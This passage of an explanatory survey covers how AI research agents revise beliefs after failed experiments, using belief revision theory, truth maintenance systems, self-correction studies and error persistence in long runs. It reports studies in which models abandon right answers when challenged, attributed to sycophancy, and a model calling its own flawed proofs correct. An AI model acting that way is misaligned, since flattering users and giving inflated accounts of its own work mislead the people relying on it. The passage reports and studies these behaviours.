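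Logic alone doesn't settle which belief is wrong, but probabilities usually make one a more likely candidate than another, as the philosopher Jon Dorling showed in 1979. The earlier calculation for a strong rerun, which lowered the probability that the filter works from 80% to 47%, assumed that the rerun script was sound. Suppose instead that the script may be broken, and that a broken script shows no gain 90% of the time whether or not the filter works. The table shows what the agent should believe after seeing no gain, for three levels of initial trust in the script.

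| Chance that the script is sound, before | Chance that the filter works, after | Chance that the script is sound, after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | 100% |
| 90% | 55% | 77% |
| 50% | 71% | 27% |

If the agent wrote the script hurriedly and never checked it, it should look for a bug before doubting the filter. If it has tested the script thoroughly, the filter is probably at fault. If the script detects a change known to help, a test the AITRAP case suggests, the agent can trust the script more and move up the table. The agent should decide how far it trusts the script before seeing the result, because otherwise it can save any conclusion by deciding afterwards that the script was unreliable.

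### Comparing explanations of a failed experiment

Research agents commonly respond to a failed experiment by writing a single reflection on what went wrong. Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, argue that this leads to both kinds of mistake. An agent that fixes on one cause may keep adjusting the settings of a flawed design, or it may abandon the whole line of work along with the evidence it had collected. Their system, SAGE, compares several causes before it acts:

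1. If a run produced no measurements at all, SAGE treats this as a fault in the code and tries to repair it.
2. Otherwise, a model proposes three to five explanations. Each must cite evidence from the run and blame either the method or the design of the experiment. If the explanations are too alike, the model tries again.
3. A separate model call, with instructions to be sceptical, checks each explanation against its evidence and scores how serious the problem is.
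4. A fixed rule converts the most serious explanation into an action, from accepting the result to changing the method, redesigning the experiment or abandoning the hypothesis. SAGE can abandon a hypothesis at most twice in a run.
5. Before it does so, another model call judges whether the run produced valid data. If the judge is at least 60% confident that it did, SAGE refines the method instead of abandoning the hypothesis.

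Ma, Chu and colleagues tested SAGE on twelve research topics in five fields. It obtained usable measurements on eleven, while the same system using ordinary reflection did so on five. Two of the reflection system's failures came from unrelated technical faults. Excluding those two topics, SAGE succeeded on nine of ten and the reflection system on five. The reflection system only chose to "refine" its work, at most twice per topic, while SAGE switched between kinds of repair on seven topics. In a forecasting project, for example, SAGE traced implausible error scores to a wrong denominator in the error measure. An agent that trusted those scores could have rejected a sound forecasting method.

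These results count runs with usable measurements, not how often SAGE found the true cause. Many of the reflection system's failures were programs that never ran properly, so SAGE's separate repair step may explain much of its advantage. On the biology topic, SAGE redesigned the experiment three times without removing the underlying defect.

The check on valid data protects weak or negative findings, which may be worth reporting. But it still lets SAGE abandon a hypothesis when the judge decides that the run failed to produce valid data, even though such a run is no evidence against the hypothesis. This seems to have happened on the only two topics where SAGE abandoned hypotheses, since the logged cause on both was a "phantom run".

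### Changing as little as possible

After choosing a culprit, the agent has to decide how much else to give up. The standard formal account is the AGM theory, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who set it out in *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985). It represents a reasoner's beliefs as a set $B$ of sentences that includes everything they logically imply. The reasoner can *expand* the set by adding a sentence, *contract* it by giving one up, or *revise* it by adding a sentence that contradicts what is already there. To revise by new evidence $e$, the reasoner first gives up whatever implies that $e$ is false and then adds $e$:

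$$B * e = (B \div \lnot e) + e.$$

The guiding idea is minimal change: a reasoner should give up no more than it has to. To contract, it finds the largest subsets of its beliefs that no longer imply the unwanted sentence, selects the best of these subsets and keeps what they have in common. The five assumptions behind the rerun have five such subsets, each leaving out one assumption. Choosing the best subset requires a ranking of how readily the reasoner would give up each belief, and the ranking has to come from outside the theory. The probabilities in the table above are one possible source. (Gärdenfors and Makinson call this ranking "epistemic entrenchment", which is different from keeping a belief merely because one already holds it.)

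Minimal change is a good defence against premature discarding, because an agent that restarted the whole project after every surprise would lose a lot of sound work. But the theory leaves out why a reasoner believes something. Suppose the agent decided on day two that it did not need to correct labels by hand because the filter already removed the bad ones. If it later gives up its belief that the filter works, the belief about hand correction is still consistent with everything that remains. An agent that removes only contradictions will therefore keep that belief, even though it no longer has any reason to hold it.

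Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can hardly avoid keeping beliefs after the evidence for them has been discredited, because they don't keep track of their reasons for most of what they believe. A computer program can avoid this by recording its reasons for each conclusion.

### Truth maintenance systems

A truth maintenance system is a program that stores each belief with its reasons. Jon Doyle introduced the idea in *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979). In Doyle's program, a belief can have several justifications, and it is "in" as long as at least one of them works. Each justification lists the beliefs that must be in for it to work, and may also list beliefs that must be "out". No belief may support itself through a circle of justifications.

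The list of beliefs that must be out lets the program handle undercutting defeaters. The agent could record that the day-one comparison supports the filter as long as "test examples leaked into training" is out. If it finds a leak, that belief comes in, and the filter goes out along with everything that rested only on it. If the report of a leak turns out to be wrong, the filter and the beliefs that rested on it come back in. When two beliefs contradict each other, the program traces their justifications back to the underlying assumptions and gives up one of them.

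Johan de Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) describes a version that labels each belief with every smallest set of assumptions that would be enough to support it. An agent can then see what it would lose under each possible explanation of a failure, before deciding which explanation is right. Here are such labels for the six experiments that used filtered data:

| Finding | Assumptions that support it | If the day-one gain was luck | If there was a leak |
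|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A lower learning rate raises accuracy | No leak | Keep | Drop |
| 2. With that learning rate, a wider network raises accuracy | No leak | Keep | Drop |
| 3. Correcting labels by hand is unnecessary, because the filter removes the bad ones | No leak *and* a real day-one gain | Drop | Drop |
| 4. Bad labels caused most of the model's errors | No leak *and* a real day-one gain | Drop | Drop |
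| 5. Training for more than 30 passes adds nothing | No leak, *or* sound results from separate runs on unfiltered data | Keep | Keep |
| 6. The model takes 40 milliseconds per image | Accurate timing | Keep | Keep |

If the filter does nothing, the comparison behind finding 1 was still fair, because both learning rates had the same harmless training data. If test examples leaked into the training data, the lower learning rate may have won only because it helped the model memorise them. The agent should then discard finding 1. It should also discard finding 2, which depends on finding 1 and would be unreliable anyway because it used the same leaked data. It can keep finding 5, which has independent support, and finding 6, which never depended on accuracy.

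The agent therefore has two findings to drop in one case and four in the other. Without the labels, a cautious agent would rerun all six, because they all used the filtered data, and a careless one would rerun none. Even with the labels, a quick check of findings 1 and 2 would be sensible if the agent goes back to unfiltered training data, because it would be applying them under new conditions.

Doyle and de Kleer designed their systems for programs that reason in explicit steps, so the reasons are available to store. A language-model agent has to write down its own reasons, and it can get them wrong. If it forgets to record a dependency, it keeps a false finding after discarding the belief that supported it. If it lists the filter as a reason for every finding that merely used the filtered data, it discards sound findings when it rejects the filter. Ordinary software can automatically log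 which files each experiment used, which at least gives the agent a complete list of findings to examine.

### The withdrawn mathematics papers

Mathematicians already record many of these dependencies, because they normally name the earlier results that a proof uses. *A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes a team of AI agents that worked on ten research-level problems over three days. To locate gaps and direct repairs, the team drew diagrams of how the claims in each proof depended on one another.

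In a larger case in October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two dependent papers used.

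The sign error is an undercutting defeater. It shows that the proof fails but not that the theorem is false, and another proof might still establish the theorem. OpenAI was nevertheless right to withdraw the paper, since readers of a mathematical paper are expected to accept the theorem because of the proof. It also had to withdraw the two dependent papers, because a mathematician could have checked every other line in them and still missed the inherited mistake. The remaining 719 papers stayed up because they did not use the faulty construction, so the error was no reason to reject them.

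Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) add in *On mass-produced math* that 14 other proofs needed repairs, which they describe as normal in frontier mathematics. A repair replaces a faulty reason with a sound one, so the conclusion and whatever depends on it can stay. About 42% of the results also came with complete proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. If Lean rejects a lemma, every theorem that relies on it loses its proof too. A person still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem, and as of 10 October Leech and colleagues knew of nobody who had confirmed this for the release.

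Dependencies between results are harder to trace in empirical research than in mathematics. A mathematics paper cites the construction it uses, but an agent's sixth experiment may depend on the filter only through a default setting the agent chose days earlier.

### Agents that keep a record of their beliefs

Several recent systems make research agents write down their hypotheses and the evidence for each. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which stores every hypothesis with a probability, a status, the earlier hypotheses it came from and a log that the agent can add to but not erase. The agent can change a probability only by attaching evidence that passes a validation check. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at a probability of 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it shelves hypotheses that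 it can't test further.

Takahara and Mizoguchi gave their agent questions about which crystal structures a fixed simulation model favours, and why. In one project, the agent's confidence in a plausible textbook explanation fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version then fell from 0.58 to 0.18. Its confidence in another idea rose from 0.45 to 0.83 after two tests, and that idea became part of the final answer. Over three runs, an agent with the same model and tools but an ordinary planning scaffold spent an average of 83% of its research steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. That agent had nowhere to record a belief, which partly explains why it never updated one. The comparison measured how the agents worked and did not test whether their answers were right.

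The protocol may do little to prevent entrenchment. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported. The agent may have given high probabilities only to good hypotheses, or, as Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge, it may not have tested them severely enough. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for counting as supported. Because only attached evidence can change a probability, refuting a parent hypothesis does not automatically lower the probability of one built from it. A truth maintenance system would reconsider the merged hypothesis at once.

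In *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent keeps several rival causal models, each specifying which quantities affect which others, any hidden factors, and the equations that connect them. The agent chooses an experiment for which the models predict different results and records each prediction before running it. When a prediction fails, the agent describes the pattern that the model did not capture, then makes the smallest set of edits that would account for it, adjusting numbers and equations before changing the causal structure. It rejects a revised model that explains the latest result but contradicts earlier ones.

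Zhao and colleagues tested EvoSCM on simulated worlds whose physical laws differ from real ones. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 56% of the problems at the first attempt, compared with 7% for a baseline agent using the same model. It also ran fewer experiments than the baseline (1,685 compared with 2,206). Its preference for small edits resembles minimal change in AGM, but it can lead an agent to keep a wrong structure for a long time by adjusting the numbers in it. The requirement to fit all the earlier evidence and the competition from rival models both limit this risk.

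EPICOMPASS arranges hypotheses in a tree. For each hypothesis, it stores a degree of belief and labels every experiment's result as supporting, conflicting or irrelevant. Each branch records which conflicts a new hypothesis resolves and which results it can no longer explain. Every new experiment or hypothesis triggers a fresh comparison with all the evidence so far, and the agent reviews the whole tree before submitting its answer.

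*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested EPICOMPASS on NewtonBench, a set of problems about discovering altered physical laws. Compared with a simple agent that alternates between reasoning and acting, EPICOMPASS raised accuracy from 46.6% to 60.9% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 37.7% to 53.0% with Gemini 3.7 Flash. With Flash-Lite, the share of runs in which the agent noticed conflicting evidence but didn't revise its belief fell from 15.7% to 9.5%, or about 15 fewer runs out of 243.

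Tracking beliefs produced only part of the improvement. When Yu and colleagues removed the belief updates, Flash-Lite lost 3.2 of the 14.3 points it had gained on NewtonBench, and 11.1 of the 14.8 it had gained on a set of problems about enzyme reactions. Much of the rest came from generating several candidate hypotheses and reviewing the final answer.

Testing a hypothesis on its own was less dependable than weighing it against rivals. On the enzyme problems, a version of POPPER that reported only whether each test passed or failed raised Flash-Lite's accuracy from 64.2% to 75.3%, but lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 87.7% to 70.4%. EPICOMPASS raised both, to 79.0% and 90.1%. The stronger model's accuracy may have dropped because a bare "fail" led it to abandon correct answers. Yu and colleagues did not count how often agents gave up a true hypothesis, so their results can't confirm this.

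EvoSCM and EPICOMPASS also handle rebutting evidence better than undercutting evidence. Both define the evidence as everything observed so far, so each experiment adds to it. This works in a simulated laboratory, where the measurements may be noisy but the instrument is never broken. If an agent with the leaked data filter used either method as described, it would keep requiring every new hypothesis to explain the inflated day-one score. It would need a way to mark that score as unsound and reconsider every belief the score had helped support.

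### Whether the scaffold makes enough difference

All these records are part of the scaffold, and Ríos-García and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold explained only 1.5% of the variation in agents' performance. This result does not settle whether developers should build a belief record or wait for a better model, because the scaffolds compared kept no explicit record of beliefs and the reasons for them. Yu and colleagues, and Zhao and colleagues, kept the model fixed and obtained large gains by changing the scaffold.

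Those gains came from short problems with a hidden law to find. On a ten-week project, an agent has to maintain a much larger record and notice dependencies that nobody has listed. The model also matters, since Takahara and Mizoguchi found that more capable models made fuller use of their protocol. A more direct test would plant a data leak in a long project, run the same model on it with and without a record of dependencies, and count the false findings it kept and the sound ones it discarded.

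## Whether a model can find its own errors by rereading

A record of dependencies helps an agent decide which other conclusions to drop after it finds a mistake, but the agent has to find the mistake first. The quickest way to look for one is to reread its own work, which takes a model seconds. Repeating the data-filter comparison might take hours of computing.

### What counts as intrinsic self-correction

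*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model revising its answer without outside feedback. In the usual test, a model answers a question, reviews its answer in response to a standard instruction, and answers again with the review in its context. If the model also sees a failed software test, a search result or a person's criticism, the correction is not intrinsic, because that information could have revealed the error.

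The agent with the data filter could notice by rereading that it trained only one model on each side of the day-one comparison, or that its filter script opens the folder of test examples. Both are undercutting defeaters, and the evidence for them is already in its notes and code. Rereading can't show whether the two-point gain was luck, because that depends on what further runs would score.

### The argument that it cannot work

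Huang, Chen and colleagues ask why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct one to begin with. Spelled out, the argument against intrinsic self-correction runs as follows:

1. The model that reviews an answer is the model that wrote it, with the same knowledge.
2. Recognising an error takes the same ability as avoiding it.
3. So a model that has made an error is unable to recognise it.
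4. A review will therefore change answers more or less at random. If most of them were right, accuracy will fall.

A model reviewing its own answer has the same knowledge as when it wrote it, but may use that knowledge better. Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, argue that models sometimes answer wrongly despite knowing the right answer, so a first attempt understates what they can do. A review also gives the model more room to reason. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its reasoning limit of 32,768 tokens (short pieces of text) on its first attempt at an Olympiad problem, and reviewing the attempt gave it a second allowance.

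For some problems, recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. Checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 is easier than finding the two factors of 8,633. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes a similar gap for factual knowledge: people recognise a name in a list more easily than they recall it, and a model that checks a fact only has to choose between "true" and "false".

Experiments on whether models benefit from this gap have had mixed results. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models judged each step of their own solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that approved every step would have scored the same on both measures, and a model that rejected every step of a mostly wrong solution would have scored higher on judging. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification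 Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) reports a less encouraging test, in which Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question. On average, at least one answer was right for 92% of questions. But when the model chose among its answers by self-verification, its accuracy was within one percentage point of that of its first answers on all four sets of questions.

Even if a model can recognise some of its errors, reviewing its answers may lower its accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula for the net effect. Let $A$ be the accuracy before the review, $r$ the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and $h$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Then

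$$\text{change in accuracy} = (1-A)\,r - A\,h.$$

If 80% of a model's first answers are right, rereading raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it corrects is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils. If 95% are right, the share it corrects must be more than nineteen times as large. So a fall in accuracy does not prove that the model was changing answers at random.

The formula also gives no credit for replacing one wrong answer with another. In research, an agent that stops relying on a false conclusion has made progress even if it has nothing better to put in its place.

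### The early experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues tested four models on school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions that required common sense. Each model reviewed its answers up to twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Maths: first answer | After one review | After two | Common sense: first answer | After one review | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
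| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 | 88.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 36.5 |

Earlier studies had reported large gains from self-correction on the same sets of questions. Huang, Chen and colleagues traced those gains to the stopping rule. The earlier researchers compared each answer with the correct one and ended the review as soon as the model was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. In Zhang's formula, this sets $h$ to zero, and accuracy cannot fall. When Huang, Chen and colleagues used the same rule, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7% instead of falling to 41.8%. A research agent cannot use this rule because it has no answer key.

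One study gave the model fuller instructions for the review than for the first attempt. Putting the fuller instructions in the first prompt raised the initial score on that study's writing task from 53.0 to 81.8, and a review then lowered it to 75.1.

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor et al., 2023) tested finding errors separately from fixing them. Models read 2,186 step-by-step solutions to puzzles such as sorting words alphabetically, and had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best but was right only 52.9% of the time, while people with no special expertise agreed with one another almost perfectly on the same task. When the models judged each step separately and wrote out their reasoning, they reported many more errors in solutions that had none. An agent that frequently retests its conclusions runs the same risk of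 false alarms.

When Tyen and colleagues told models where the error was, accuracy rose on all five types of puzzle, and few right answers became wrong. They concluded that models fail at finding errors more than at fixing them. But the true location is outside information, and a model's own guess at it can lead to fewer repairs. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 noticed 81.5% of its errors and repaired 26.8% of them. When it received its own guesses about where the errors were, it repaired only 15.5%. *MMErroR* (2026), a test with questions about images, found that marking the wrong step helped models a little and naming the type of error helped them more. An agent that suspects an error somewhere in its notes may therefore still be unable to correct it.

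Models can give up right answers without hearing any argument against them. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the FlipFlop experiment, in which ten models answered classification questions and then had each answer challenged with one of five phrases. Overall, the models changed 46% of their answers and their accuracy fell by 17%. When the challenge was only "Are you sure?", they changed 27.3% of their answers and accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points. Adding "I don't think so" before the question more than doubled both figures. Laban and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with the user.

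When asked "Are you sure?", the models changed 36.4% of their wrong answers and 24.8% of their right ones, so the changes were not completely random. But a change of mind at those rates is weak evidence of an error. By Bayes' rule, a conclusion with an 80% chance of being true would still have a 73% chance after the model abandoned it. That is about the same as after the weak rerun of the filter comparison, and discarding the conclusion would be just as premature.

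### Whether better prompts rescue it

Liu and colleagues argue that Huang, Chen and colleagues got such poor results partly because of how they ran the review. According to Liu and colleagues, a fair test needs a neutral prompt that doesn't hint the answer is wrong, and a temperature of zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next token instead of choosing partly at random.

In one example, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" as the place to find a snake in tall grass. When then told to find problems with its answer, it pointed out that snakes also live elsewhere and switched to "tropical forest". When instead asked only whether the answer was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

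Under these conditions, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.9% to between 76.0% and 76.5%. In the 2023 experiment, its accuracy on the same questions had fallen to 38.1%, so the prompt and temperature seem to explain nearly all of that drop. But the largest gain amounts to about seven questions out of 1,221, so the review no longer hurt accuracy but didn't improve it much. When the model had first answered without giving any reasoning, the better version of the review brought its accuracy to 75.9%, the same as when the first prompt asked for reasoning.

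Even a neutral review prompt can lower accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five different review instructions for the same initial answers to yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, though the neutral one lowered it the least.

### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss their own errors because they don't know better or because they don't use what they know. Tsui inserted the same error in two places: in the user's message, and in the model's own half-finished answer. When a user claimed that 1 + 1 = 3, a model pointed out the mistake. When the same claim stood in its own answer, it simply stopped there. Tsui measures the difference as

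$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's answer})}{P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{same error in the user's message})}.$$

Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning the models were on average 64.5% less likely to recover from an error in their own answer than from the same error made by a user. At that level, a model that recovers from 60% of a user's errors would recover from only about 21% of the same errors in its own answer.

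Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "Wait" contains no information about the question, so the models must already have been able to correct many of these errors. This contradicts the argument that a model can't recognise an error in its own work. Tsui attributes the blind spot to how seldom models see such corrections in training. In most of the ordinary training collections Tsui examined, the typical example contained no word that might begin a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples written by reasoning models often contained dozens. A little further training on examples with corrections greatly reduced the blind spot in one model.

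These results don't show that "Wait" would fix most mistakes in practice. Tsui inserted errors that the models were often able to correct, but models often can't correct the errors they make on their own. When Tsui presented models' own errors as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. The benchmark also contains only wrong answers, so the 89.3% figure doesn't account for any right answers that a model might abandon after "Wait".

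Changing the label on a claim has a similar effect. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, took a false claim from a model's own reasoning and presented it again, word for word, as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in memory. The share of cases in which the model explicitly rejected the claim rose by 23 to 93 percentage points, with statistically significant increases in 10 of 12 comparisons. Final answers did not improve in the same way, because the models had often worked out the right value without mentioning the mistake. Correcting a mistake without mentioning it may be enough for a single question, but in a long run the false claim stays in the agent's notes, where a later step can use it.

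A scaffold could therefore present old conclusions to the agent as if they came from someone else. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends something similar, reviewing work in a new session without the conversation that produced it. The scaffold should not also tell the agent to trust its notes. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, models almost never adopted a false claim from an outside source by default, but a single instruction to accept the claim without checking removed that resistance.

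A follow-up to Tsui's work offers a mathematical explanation. Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, describe how a small disturbance in a model's internal state carries over from one token to the next. They multiply these effects together over the whole text and take the spectral radius $\rho$ of the result, which indicates whether a disturbance tends to grow or fade. In their theory, the blind spot occurs exactly when $\rho \geq 1$: the error doesn't fade, and it makes the model more confident in the text that follows from it. A word such as "Wait" restores self-correction if its relative effect on the internal state, $\kappa$, is large enough:

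$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

This explanation has serious problems. When $\rho \geq 1$, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so any word that has an effect should work as well as "Wait". Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that the threshold is "vacuous" there, and reproduce Tsui's result using $\rho = 0.95$, a value at which their theorem predicts no blind spot. The theory also depends on a difference between errors a model generates and errors that reach it as text, but Tsui inserted both versions of each error as text. Tsui's training-data explanation has better support, because changing the training changed the blind spot.

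### How far the 2023 verdict still holds

Reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of thought before answering, have little or no blind spot on Tsui's benchmark, but they still rarely change an answer once they have reached one. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems. After a model first reached a possible answer, more than 90% of its further reflections confirmed that answer, and mostly fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. These reflections took up 17% to 48% of the text and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Confirmation isn't necessarily a failure, since a good reviewer should confirm a right answer. The count also leaves out any errors the models caught before their first answer.

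How much a review helps depends heavily on whether the model has something definite to check. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on several kinds of task. In one, the model had to set variables to true or false so that a logical formula came out true, which is hard to do but easy to check. Reviewing raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without turning any right answers wrong, and raised Gemini 3 Pro Preview's from 97% to 100%.

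On expert-level multiple-choice questions, where a model can't check its answer so directly, reviewing its answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy only from 34.2% to 35.4%. The model corrected 16% of its wrong answers but changed 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rose only because about two-thirds of the first answers were wrong. If 80% of them had been right, the same rates would have lowered accuracy by about 19 percentage points.

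Zhang's results for 29 openly available models are similarly uneven. Reviewing lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Llama 3.1 8B gained 25.5 points on mathematics, even though the review changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. Some such gains may have nothing to do with reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) found that, in small and medium-sized models, most of the apparent effect of reviewing came from changes in whether the scoring program could read the answer.

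Huang and Yang provide the strongest evidence against the 2023 verdict. They had one model solve problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, without web search, code or other tools:

1. The model writes a proof and then tries to improve it.
2. A new prompt tells the same model to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap, without fixing anything.
3. The model can review this list and remove mistaken complaints.
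4. It revises the proof and returns to the examination.
5. It accepts a proof only if the proof passes five examinations, and gives up if serious errors keep appearing.

This procedure solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The same models had scored 21% to 38% when each chose the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena, an independent group that evaluates models, then tried the procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university competition, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. Some of the gain probably came from the extra computation. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), a system called Aletheia has since applied a similar cycle of writing, checking and revising to research-level mathematics.

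The separate examination may be important. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, found that a model that wrote and judged a proof in the same response tended to call it correct, even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. (They later trained the model to judge its own proofs more honestly.)

The 2023 finding that language models can't correct their own reasoning no longer holds in general. They can do it well when the work itself contains what they need to check, as a proof or a logical formula does. The finding still holds in many cases where the model has only its own impression to go on. To check an empirical conclusion such as "the filter adds two points", an agent can reread the calculation and the code behind it as it would a proof, but it needs another experiment to find out whether the gain was real.

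### Reflection in long research tasks

Research agents have had little success improving whole reports by rereading them. *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that search the web and write reports with citations, using 50 research questions for which experts had written detailed marking criteria. When the agents revised their reports without outside feedback on what was wrong, they met 15% to 26% of the criteria they had previously missed, but stopped meeting 13% to 16% of those they had previously met. Their scores changed by +2.4, +0.1 and −0.5 points, depending on the model.

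The agents ran new searches while revising, so this was not purely intrinsic self-correction, but they did not direct those searches at what was missing. When Sabharwal and colleagues told them where their research fell short, scores rose by 8 to 15 points. That advice came from the marking criteria, so an ordinary reviewer's advice might help less. The agents also rewrote the entire report each time, which may explain some of the losses. An agent that edited only the claims it had reason to doubt would put less of its sound work at risk.

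Reflection has worked better when an agent has experimental results to reflect on. In *Does Verbal Self-Reflection Transfer to Long-Horizon Scientific Discovery?*, Tan, Tsang and Qian tested an agent that searches for new stable materials in a simulated laboratory. After each campaign of experiments, the agent wrote a reflection on what had happened and used it in the next. Over eight campaigns in each of 30 chemical systems, these reflections raised the number of new stable materials per campaign by 4.6 with a smaller model and 6.5 with a larger one. The agent improved from one campaign to the next, which suggests it was learning from its record and not just having lucky runs.

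The reflections also led the agent to concentrate on families of materials that had already come close to being stable, and to try fewer other compositions. Tan and colleagues warn that this could make an agent settle too early in searches where stable materials are rarer, though they did not test such a case. The agent would then abandon lines of work it had hardly examined. They also found that the agent did not always act on its reflections, so it could write down the right lesson and still not follow it in the next campaign.

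## How an early mistake persists through a long run

An agent misses many of its mistakes when it rereads its work, and they stay in its context as it continues. Mukherjee (2026), in *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, reports on a chemistry agent that made a mistake while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver and bile ducts, and then kept going. *Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes another chemistry agent that got the product of a reaction wrong. It repeated similar queries about the product's properties instead of revising the product, and based its final answer on the mistake.

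Such mistakes are common in drug research tasks. In *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test based on early drug development, agents had to decide whether a program should advance, and they succeeded in only 35% of 230 runs. Some relied on a single measurement when several had to agree, so the next experiments would have started from a wrong assumption.

A mistake can survive for several reasons, and a remedy that works for one may do nothing for another.

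### Errors that make more errors likely

If a model gets each step right with probability $p$, its chance of completing $t$ steps without a mistake is $p^t$. At 99% accuracy per step, that chance falls below one half after 69 steps. This assumes that accuracy stays constant, but accuracy can fall as a model's own errors accumulate.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested models on a long task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later turns incorrect. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best, Qwen3-32B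 answering without written reasoning, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns.

Accuracy could have fallen because the text grew longer or because it contained errors. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy on turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models were still less accurate than on turn 1, so length does some harm, though it barely affected models with more than 200 billion parameters. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were, including the largest. Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that a language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of errors is likely to continue with another error.

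Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not show the effect. They were as accurate on turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a correct history. Their written reasoning did not refer back to their earlier totals. This is safe here because all the numbers are still in the context, so the model can add them up again. An agent would have to repeat the training runs to rederive "the filter adds two points", so this protection may not extend to research conclusions.

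Telling the models to check their previous total before each turn helped much less. Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the checking used up their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, and the shorter this window was, the longer the model kept going. This method suits a running total because the latest total summarises everything before it, but a research project has no single number that does this.

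Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' notes on failed runs in three more realistic tests of agents. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These figures are rough because they include any failed run in which the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, which can happen for other reasons.

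### Failed attempts that shape the next one

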